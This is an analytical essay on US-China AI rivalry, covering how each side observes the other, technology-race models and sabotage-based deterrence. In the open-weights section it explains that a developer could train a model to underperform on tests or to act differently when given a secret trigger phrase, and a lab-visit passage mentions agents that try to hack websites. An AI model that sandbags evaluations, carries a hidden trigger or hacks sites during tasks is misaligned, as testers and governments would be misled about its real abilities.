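- **Training methods that stop agents from cheating.** These make an agent safer, but also more useful for almost any task.
- **Complete hacking tests.** A simulated network with automatic scoring measures how dangerous a model is, but a developer can also use it to train the model to hack.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, is hard to classify as safe or risky to share. A tool that shows when a model is deceiving its testers would be valuable to both countries, but it might also show engineers why the model fails at mathematics and how to fix it. Researchers could perhaps share a finding, such as a sign of deception in a published open-weight model, while withholding the tools they use on their own unreleased models. American officials made a similar distinction with locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

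### Would talks slow only the United States?

Trump's reluctance to add guardrails, described in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), comes from wanting to protect the American lead. Even if both countries accepted the same limits, those limits might constrain American companies more. An American company that broke them would have to worry about courts, journalists and its own staff, while a Chinese laboratory could break them with its government's help and much less fear of exposure.

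This is a serious argument against an agreement to limit training without a way to check it, but a weak one against the present dialogue, which commits neither side to slow anything. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in 2026 because of its own safety problems, not at a diplomat's request. China has also held its companies back, as it did with chatbots in 2023. At the moment the US is slowing China, since the delays that Z.ai and Moonshot now expect come from American chip rules and defences against distillation.

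## What can each side learn about the other without any agreement?

Organic transparency gives the US and China some evidence about each other, even without an agreement. Some of this evidence appears before a model is released, some appears a year late, and some is much easier to fake than the rest. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, thinks it would be impossible to check whether China kept a promise on AI, and he is right as far as inspections go. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

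### Papers and technical reports

Chinese laboratories often explain how they built a model. In December 2024, for example, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 processors, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. A foreign analyst can use such figures to judge how efficiently the company uses its chips. DeepSeek noted that the dollar figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, but many readers took it for the full cost of catching up with OpenAI.

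A laboratory that lies about its method risks being caught, because other engineers will try the method and find that it doesn't work. It can lie about its resources much more safely, because nobody outside the company can count its chips. A laboratory that had trained a model on smuggled chips would have good reason to leave them out of its paper. Laboratories also choose when to publish, usually with the model or after it, and may never publish a method that gives them a large advantage.

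Published knowledge helps only those who read it. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that Chinese scientists cite American work far more than the reverse, and that Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. The study seems to cover science in general, and AI engineers read many papers they never cite, so Americans may know more about Chinese AI than it suggests. They still have a lot to read, since authors based in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American publisher of computer science, put out in 2025 (The Wire China, 2026).

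### Open weights as evidence

Outsiders learn most about a Chinese model when its developer publishes the weights. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open models are unusually easy to check because researchers anywhere can test them without trusting the developer or building special equipment. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 are an example. Testers can also remove a model's safeguards and see how much help it gives an attacker.

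A developer can't easily make a published model look better than it is on a test the developer has never seen, but it can more easily make the model look worse. It could train the model to fail certain tests, or to behave differently when given a secret phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase might never find out. There is no good evidence that any major developer has done this to mislead a foreign government, but testers should treat a low score on a dangerous skill with more caution than a high one.

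Low scores can also occur without any deception. The Wire China reports that researchers have improved open models at modest cost and adapted them for biological and cyber harm. Testing a model as published therefore shows only the minimum a determined user could do with it.

Testers can start on the day of release, but the laboratory may have had the model for months by then. A company's best published model is also not always its best model. The Chinese company Baidu, for example, used to keep its models closed and now publishes the weights of some of its flagships, according to HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University.

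Beijing can examine American open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, in the same way. It learns less about the American frontier from them, because the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed.

### What a paying customer can find out

A customer can still question a closed model and compare its answers with a rival's. Fortune (2026), drawing on Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 on Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. By March 2026 the lead was 39 points, or 2.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0.

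The percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. The difference in points is more informative. Arena's ratings work much like those in chess, where the chance that the higher-rated side wins depends on the difference, d:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With d = 39, users should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. With d = 300, they would have preferred it about 85% of the time. So the Chinese models have closed much of the gap in user preference.

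Prices are public too. In autumn 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million tokens (fragments of words) written by V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for the same number from Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*. An outsider cannot tell from these prices whether V4 Pro is cheaper to run, because DeepSeek may be accepting a smaller profit or even a loss to win customers.

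Customers learn about a product as soon as it goes on sale, but the company controls what they see. It can change the model behind the service without telling anyone, block certain questions, and hide the model's reasoning. The company also learns about its customers, which is how Anthropic counted the exchanges it attributed to Moonshot.

Both countries' companies and governments are narrowing this route. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their services in China. According to Fudan University, these two companies and Google have begun to coordinate against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their defences may also stop Chinese researchers who only want to test a model. In October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. CAISI can presumably keep testing Chinese weights,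 but fewer American officials will have used a Chinese model themselves.

### Joint research and conferences

Scientists who write a paper together learn about each other's work before anyone else can read it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced these partnerships using the institutions listed on 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science database. They divide the period into four phases, including a peak in collaboration from 2017 to 2021 and a split of the research world into two camps from 2022. Marina Zhang told The Wire China that US-Chinese collaboration in AI peaked in 2019.

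Other counts give a slightly different date. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford's figures, in which the number of joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. Both results can be right, because joint papers can grow in number while becoming a smaller share of all papers. The study also links a fall in international machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to a decline in American-Chinese ones.

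All these counts have the same weaknesses as evidence of what rivals know. They measure papers rather than conversations, and they largely miss work that companies keep private. They also lag, because a joint paper published this year may come from a partnership that ended last year. The loss from fewer partnerships is also partly scientific. An earlier analysis of 350,000 AI scientists reached the conclusion stated in its title, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*.

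Conferences bring together people who have never worked with each other. The largest in machine learning, NeurIPS, had about 25,000 attendees in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers. Tsinghua University had the most authors on those papers, followed by Google, according to KrASIA. Chinese companies also took part, and a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers. Results are usually more than half a year old when presented, because papers are due in May and the conference is in December. Informal conversations there are more up to date, but listeners have to judge which claims to believe.

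Politics threatened this exchange in 2026. On 23 March the organisers of NeurIPS published rules that appeared to ban anyone from an institution under US sanctions, such as Huawei. They reversed the rules four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential official body, still refuses to count papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements. Mengye Ren, who handled the conference's communications in 2025, told The Wire China that he sees very few, if any, collaborations between the two countries, and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

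### People who change jobs

An engineer who moves to a competitor brings a lot of knowledge that isn't in any paper, such as which experiments failed. A government can track where this expertise goes through papers and public profiles, but it can't learn from them what the engineer knows.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 worked at American institutions and had taken their first degree in China, a rough sign of origin. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

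A count of DeepSeek's staff seems to show the opposite. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked at all 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart wrote programs to reconstruct where each researcher had worked and studied, so they could identify people who had left China and come back.

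The two studies don't contradict each other. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were already working in America, while Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would naturally be in China. We can't tell from either sample what share of all Chinese AI researchers stay in America. Both samples also miss engineers who publish nothing, who may know the most about an unreleased model.

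Even a few moves can matter. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. In the other direction, seven of the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

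A career is hard to fake, but what people know goes out of date within months, and many are bound by promises to their old employers. The flow of researchers may also be shrinking. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that a growing number of talented Chinese researchers are choosing never to come to America. *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (Park, 2026) reports that some of the best-known people in China's AI industry now need official approval to travel abroad.

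### Visits to laboratories

In spring 2026 a group of British and American AI writers and experts spent nine days visiting Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes engineers who used Anthropic's Claude Code to build their own models, although the service is blocked in China, and judged new models by Western evaluators' reports. A developer who trained agents said the main difficulty was keeping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had built its own safety framework, based partly on METR's work. Engineers at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated".

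These things would have been hard to learn from a paper. A visitor can ask what worries an engineer, and an offhand answer may be more honest than a company's official statement. But the visitors met only a few people at each company, and their hosts wanted to make a good impression. A source quoted in the Beijing News called the trip a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Formal meetings offered little chance of a useful answer about politics, and Lingua Sinica heard only in a late-night conversation that the regulator was leaving the companies fairly free for now.

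White's *Eight Days in China* also reports on meetings with founders, researchers and investors in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in late April. He seems to have travelled with the same group, so where the two accounts agree, both visitors may be repeating what the same hosts told them.

### Chips, accounts and public notices

AI laboratories need chips, and obtaining them creates records. Each licence application under the American rule of November 2026 shows Washington which Chinese company wants to rent computing power abroad, and where, before the chips are installed. This transparency is only partly organic because, although Beijing never agreed to it, it comes from American law rather than ordinary business.

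The same rule may also leave Washington knowing less if Chinese companies respond by buying Huawei's chips and running them at home, because they won't need to apply to anyone in America. Smugglers don't apply either, so figures for smuggled chips, such as the Institute for Progress's, are only estimates.

Company accounts are harder to fake, because auditors check them and investors can sue. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now has to publish its revenue, losses and research spending. An analyst can use these figures to estimate how large a training run the company could afford. But the accounts come out months later and don't cover each model separately. DeepSeek is private, so it publishes much less.

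Governments also reveal information in their paperwork. The US Department of Energy had to tell its suppliers about the order against DeepSeek's products, and Global Times used the department's notice to describe the order. Chinese agencies also publish notices when they buy equipment, but officials can stop publishing them once they realise the other side is reading them.

### Data centres from above

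A frontier data centre is hard to hide from satellites because it needs a large building, a large power supply and rows of cooling equipment. Private companies sell satellite images that show all of these, and analysts can use the images to roughly estimate the computing power inside.

Suppose the substation and cooling equipment suggest that a new Chinese site can draw 100 megawatts. If each chip needs between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site can power roughly 50,000 to 67,000 chips. That is probably enough to train a large model. But older Chinese chips would provide much less computing from the same electricity, and a picture of the roof doesn't show which chips are inside.

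Satellite pictures can give the earliest warning because a large data center takes many months to build, but they reveal very little about its purpose. The same building could train a new model, run models for millions of customers, or stand half empty because the chips never came. A government could also spread a training run over several ordinary sites, which would be slower and more awkward but much harder to notice.

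American sites are easier to watch, since campaigners can fly over them and read the planning documents. In 2025 an environmental group photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. Thermal images then showed that most of the turbines were running. Newspapers reported the findings, so the Chinese government had access to them too.

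### Leaks and journalism

Journalists sometimes find out about a model before its release. Unnamed sources revealed the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, for example, which no satellite picture or published weights could have shown. American companies leak as well. Metz and Tan learned from an internal memo where Meta's new researchers were born.

Leaks can come at any time, so they are the most useful way to learn about unreleased models, but they are also the least reliable. The people who blamed Z.ai's delay on American chip rules may have been right, but a company with an engineering problem would also have a reason to blame those rules. An employee may exaggerate to impress a reporter, and a company may talk up a secret project to attract investors.

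### How much should one rumour count?

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that a Chinese laboratory has a secret project to build a much stronger model. Then they hear a rumour of one. From experience, they expect such a rumour 60% of the time when a project exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that the project exists becomes

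(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

The rumour is three times as likely if the secret project exists as if it doesn't, but the project still probably doesn't exist. So few laboratories have a secret project that most rumours of one are false.

A second signal helps a lot if it is independent, meaning that the project is the only reason for the two signals to appear together. Suppose several of the laboratory's best-known researchers stop publishing, which is also three times as likely if the project exists. The chance that the project exists then rises from 25% to 50%. But if the second signal is another newspaper quoting the same engineer, the analysts have learned nothing new.

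| What the analysts observe | Chance that the project exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One rumour | 25% |
| The same engineer's rumour in two newspapers | 25% |
| A rumour, and a large new data centre | 31% |
| A rumour, and an independent signal that is just as strong | 50% |
| No rumour, although they were listening for one | 5% |

The data centre adds little evidence that the project exists, because companies also build data centres for ordinary business. The table is based on the assumption that the analysts would see one 80% of the time if the project existed and 60% if it didn't.

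The result also depends on how well the laboratory keeps secrets. If only 25% of real projects produced a rumour, hearing one would raise the chance to about 12%, and silence would barely lower it. This is a serious weakness, because governments most want to know about the projects whose owners try hardest to hide them. Nobody knows the real percentages, and an analyst who already fears China will tend to choose numbers that make each rumour look like stronger evidence. The analyst may also count the same rumour several times as it passes from a newspaper to a think tank to a congressional hearing.

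### Which country can see more?

Washington can study Chinese models closely but hears little about what happens inside Chinese companies. For Beijing it is roughly the other way round.

| Subject | What Washington can learn | What Beijing can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Often a good deal, from papers | Less, since most leading companies keep their designs secret |
| Released models | It can download the weights of many | It can mostly only question them, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access |
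| Accidents | Little, because Chinese companies need not tell the public | More, as when OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| Delays and disputes | An occasional leak | Frequent press reports, as well as lawsuits and hearings in Congress |
| Military policy | Very little in public | Published American policies, but not how well the systems work |

Chinese engineers probably also follow American AI more closely than Americans follow theirs. Those Lingua Sinica met followed their visitors on X, and one gave coding instructions in English. Few American engineers could read a Chinese technical document without a translation, though AI has made translation cheap.

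The Chinese government can learn much about its own laboratories that American officials never see. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind any AI service offered to the public, although no independent evaluator stays inside a laboratory while a model is being built. American reviews of new models are largely voluntary, so when an American company publishes a report on an accident, officials in Beijing and many officials in Washington may read it on the same day.

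Each side knows least about the other's unreleased models. A company may use such a model for months to write code and run experiments before anyone outside has tried it, and this internal use leaves little trace beyond higher electricity use. If AI systems speed up AI research, a sudden lead would first appear in these unreleased models.

Military work is nearly as hard to observe. Even if Anthropic is right that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models, outsiders don't know how well the models work or who has to approve an attack. Open weights make the problem slightly worse, because any army can download a published model, train it further on secret data and run it on its own computers without the developer or a foreign government knowing. Classified American military systems are just as hidden from Beijing.

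### Does espionage belong under organic transparency?

Spies can find out some of what the other routes miss. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) lists subjects that American intelligence officers should collect on, including loss-of-control incidents, military uses of AI, model security and ways around export controls. Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, and the views are his own. His recommendations aren't evidence of what officers already know.

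There is a reasonable case for counting espionage as organic transparency. It is routine and needs no agreement, and analysts in Washington combine stolen files with published papers to reach their conclusions. An estimate of each government's total knowledge that left out espionage would be wrong, and probably much too low.

The case against spying is that a laboratory that discovers a spy may shut out everyone else too. Mulligan notes that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI and suggests that some would respond to an appeal to make AI safe. A security officer who reads this has reason to watch the engineers who worry most about safety, who are also the people foreign safety researchers most need to talk to.

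Stolen information is also harder to use. A government that quotes it in public may expose its source, so it can rarely use it to reassure allies or correct a false rumour. Outside scientists cannot check it as they can check a claim about published weights. It can also be false, and Mulligan warns that an informant can now train an AI model at home on his past reports and use it to generate false ones that sound just like him.

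It seems better to keep espionage separate from organic transparency. Organic transparency still includes commercial satellite pictures and an ordinary customer's questions to a chatbot, but not recruited informants or campaigns that use hundreds of fraudulent accounts.

Whether organic transparency includes spying matters when someone proposes to protect it. A government could sensibly promise to keep conferences open, let researchers travel and leave published models alone, but no government would promise to let the other side's spies operate. If the term covered spying, officials who wanted to close the conferences would have a much better argument.

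## Does seeing more of a rival make a race safer?

Some models of technology races imply that a race can become more dangerous when rivals know more about each other, especially when the race is close. Most people would expect the opposite for the United States and China, because a government that knows little about its rival's AI tends to prepare for the worst.

### The case for knowing more

Suppose American officials think that a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model could be from eight months behind the best American one to three months ahead. The cautious choice is to prepare for a three-month Chinese lead, which means spending more and perhaps testing less. Chinese officials would see the Americans speed up for no obvious reason and would probably speed up too. If the Americans had known that the model was really six months behind, they would have had no reason to speed up.

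Knowing more about a rival can also give a state more time to respond. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that two states that intend to keep developing AI might still want to warn each other about large training runs, because a surprise forces the other side into an expensive emergency response. But he adds that a leading state that expects its lead to bring a lasting advantage would lose by giving notice.

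The best-known example of worst-case guessing is the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), he hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete and would make concessions. Instead, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own.

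American reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960, and the pictures showed very few Soviet launch sites. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual numbers that year at 40 American missiles and four Soviet ones.

The pictures presumably made American leaders less afraid of a sudden attack, but they did not stop the buildup. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles. The Manhattan Project also continued after American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Reassuring news about a rival probably does more good if it arrives before a government has built the factories.

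### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which knowledge can do harm. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working as intended and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The loser's precautions don't affect the outcome, because the loser never finishes its AI.

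A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The table gives the results for two teams. The last column assumes that e = 1 and μ = 2.

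| What the teams know | The winner's safety (never more than 1) | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | μ / 2e | 0% |
| Only their own capability, x | x / (1 + e) | 33% |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / e | 42% |

If the teams know nothing, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it also adds a full point of risk to the half of races the team would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so the team gains nothing by cutting safety.

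A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it can take precautions. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, which leaves a risk of 1/3.

When both teams know both capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. Defeat is as bad for the weaker team as a disaster, so it is willing to drop all its precautions and score 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team must limit its safety level to about 0.3, which makes the risk of disaster 70%. If the teams had known only their own capabilities, the stronger one would have chosen a safety level of 0.75, for a risk of 25%.

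Now suppose the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6. The stronger team can take every precaution and still win, so the risk is zero. Without knowing its rival's capability, it would have chosen 0.9 and run a 10% risk. Knowledge therefore helps when the teams are far apart and hurts when they are close. With these numbers, it does more harm than good on average. A lead of Δ occurs with density (2 − Δ)/2, and only leads below 1 carry any risk, so the average risk is

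∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12 ≈ 42%.

Even in this model, knowledge of the rival doesn't always increase the risk. If both e and μ are half as large, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know their rival's. Complete ignorance is the safest case in the model, but it isn't a realistic option. Armstrong and colleagues thought it roughly described AI research in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A company that tests each new model against its competitors' models knows much more than teams did then.

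### How much is a small lead worth?

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues use almost the same model but allow for luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, the leader wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20.

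This changes the result. In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. At lower values of m, luck matters more, so a state gains less by cutting corners. Two states that know they are evenly matched then become much more careful. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability changes its behavior less, because the rival may be well ahead or well behind.

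Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, publicly. The United States was close behind, and it prioritised its own delayed programme and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no race followed. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and did not try to catch up.

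These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. South Africa had no close competitor for the same weapon, and Argentina and Brazil had other reasons to hold back. The space race did not involve the kind of shared disaster the model is about.

The size of m for AI is hard to estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and developers know what progress requires. AI partly fits that description, because companies can predict some of the benefit of adding chips and data, but a laboratory with fewer chips can also find a better method. If m is high and a lead of four to eight months counts as close, knowing exactly where they stood might lead American and Chinese leaders to cut more corners.

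Both models also leave out factors that matter between the United States and China. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't slow down in response to the other slowing down. The teams' information is always accurate, and learning about a rival never helps a team copy that rival.

### The effects of spying

Spying breaks that last assumption, because a spy who reports how good a rival's technology is may also steal the design. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both gave the Soviet Union the American design for a plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first nuclear test in 1949. The historian David Holloway thought that without spies, the Soviets would have needed two or three more years.

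In terms of the race models, spying reveals capabilities, shortens the lead and, if the victim finds out, increases enmity. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity always increases the risk, and so does a shorter lead when both sides know about it. If that model is right, spying mostly makes a race more dangerous.

A shorter lead may sometimes reduce the risk, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* looks at when a state uses a risky technology before it has learned how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap increased the risk when the rivals were very hostile and reduced it when they were not. A desperate laggard may take a gamble it would avoid if it were closer to the leader. Spying that helps a hostile laggard catch up could therefore reduce the risk, although the anger it causes would tend to increase it.

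Published papers and open weights help a laggard catch up, as spying does, but they cause much less anger because the developer chose to release them. This is one reason to prefer organic transparency to spying, even when both reveal the same fact.

### The same look that reassures can expose a weakness

Governments also have reasons to withhold information from their rivals. Arms control agreements are rare, even though most arms races cost both sides money they could save by agreeing to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle is the transparency-security tradeoff. A state must reveal enough about its weapons to show that it is keeping its promise, but not so much that it endangers its own security.

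An agreement is possible only if one side can tolerate the least access that would satisfy the other. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev offered three, because inspectors could also spy. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about other things, and that both numbers were political rather than technical judgements. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

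The tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how it depends on a technology's civilian and military uses. Daley illustrates their argument with missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, so a rival can count silos by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector checking which one it makes may also see a company's trade secrets.

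An AI data centre is somewhere in between. Suppose China promised not to train models above a certain size, and American inspectors came to check a large site. Much of what they would want to see has a second use:

| What the inspectors ask for | What it shows about the promise | What else it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips and how they are connected | Whether the site could train a model above the limit | How much computing power China could use in a crisis |
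| When the chips were busy | Whether a long training run took place | How the laboratory organises its experiments |
| When the site broke down | Whether a gap in the records is innocent | Which cooling or power failure would stop it |

An American general who wanted to disable the site would find the last row especially useful.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a ban on superintelligence than about limits on AI in general. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see without inspections. A government could also run its military AI at other sites, so inspectors would learn less about it. And if a race could end in catastrophe, both sides should be willing to give away some secrets. However, a government could cheat by spreading its training over smaller sites.

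Daley warns that better AI may make the tradeoff harder. An analyst could combine a harmless-looking record of chip use with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected state also has to worry about what future AI might find in records it hands over today, so it may offer less. That would leave its rival with more doubt and more reason to demand access.

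Organic transparency has the same benefits and risks, but often nobody weighs them. For example, the campaigners who photographed the turbines at xAI's Memphis data centre also showed any foreign military where the site got its power.

### What would sabotage-based deterrence need each side to see?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that would depend heavily on such knowledge. If one state tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might corrupt its training data, attack a data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the site. If states expect this response, they should be deterred from trying.

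For this to work, each government has to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a popular chatbot. It also has to know how close the project is to success and where to attack it. Its rival has to understand what would provoke an attack and how far the attack would go, or the rival may mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect much of this knowledge to come from spies, and think hacking employees' phones or messages would be enough at most companies. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. They compare such inspections with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that none was hiding missiles.

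States usually limit transparency to hide their weak points, but MAIM's threat of sabotage only works if each side's data centres stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them. They also point out that training runs are unpredictable, which makes it easier to disguise sabotage as bad luck. But that unpredictability should also make ordinary failures easy to mistake for sabotage, so a Chinese laboratory whose training run failed might blame the United States.

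Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither country can watch the other well enough. He gives four reasons:

- **Governments may watch the wrong things.** They can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.
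- **Progress may be too fast.** A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence agencies understood what had happened.
- **There are too many places to watch.** Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, each spread out to some degree.
- **Watching can itself cause a crisis.** A spy who checks a rival's progress looks much like a spy who is stealing its methods.

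A state that observes its rival poorly can raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is really preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages China's work, and China retaliates. The United States could also miss a new model design that needs few extra chips, in which case China gets superintelligence before anyone tries to stop it. A state might encourage this second mistake by spreading false information that its AI is worse than it is.

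A simple calculation shows why false alarms could be common. Suppose an attack would certainly work but would cost the attacker C through retaliation. Letting a rival reach superintelligence would cost it D. If p is the chance that the rival is about to succeed, attacking is worthwhile when p × D > C, or

p > C / D.

If a government thinks defeat would be 20 times worse than retaliation, it should attack once it is more than 5% sure that its rival's project is about to succeed. When its confidence is just above 5%, about 19 out of 20 such attacks would hit projects that were not about to succeed. The more a government fears superintelligence, the less evidence it needs to attack. Its rival can make the same calculation and may decide to strike first.

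If an inspection lowered the suspicion from 6% to 2%, the attack would no longer make sense. But it could also show the would-be attacker where to strike if the suspicion came back.

### Mazarr's alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, says he would prefer a system that can survive mistakes. He and two colleagues had already criticised MAIM, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

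Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each try to learn as much as possible about the other's progress. The United States would also keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and would improve its cybersecurity, disaster planning and protection of data centres to make its society harder to damage. He compares this with Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because each side could survive a first strike and hit back, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of striking first.

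Mazarr's proposal needs less precise knowledge than MAIM does. If a country can absorb a surprise, an error of a few months in its estimate of a rival matters less. But Mazarr also wants to hide and disperse parts of the American AI system to protect them, which would make American progress harder for China to follow. If China did the same, the United States would find it harder to get the knowledge his plan calls for.

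Mazarr's plan also depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. If AI suddenly began to improve itself very quickly, a promise not to attack might not last. He accepts that leaders might act on the mere belief that this was happening.

### Knowing a rival's lead, its precautions and its intentions

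The race models are about knowing a rival's capability. Knowing how careful the rival is could have a different effect, as extending the two-team example shows. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the leader could not raise its safety level above 0.3 without risking a loss, because the laggard might drop all its precautions. If a law instead fixed the laggard's safety at 0.6, and the leader could confirm this, the laggard would score 0.6. The leader could then raise its own safety to almost 0.9 and still win, and the risk of disaster would fall from 70% to just over 10%.

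This works only if the laggard is careful and cannot quietly stop. A leader that finds its rival takes no precautions has to go back to 0.3. Silence can have a similar effect. Chinese developers publish safety results for few of their models, so an American competitor may assume they do little testing, even if they do more in private.

Knowing how dangerous the technology is may do less to slow a race than one would expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals can keep racing however large the possible catastrophe is, because winning is worth so much more than coming second. Roussel and colleagues found instead that a bad enough catastrophe would make both sides pause, so this result also depends on the model used.

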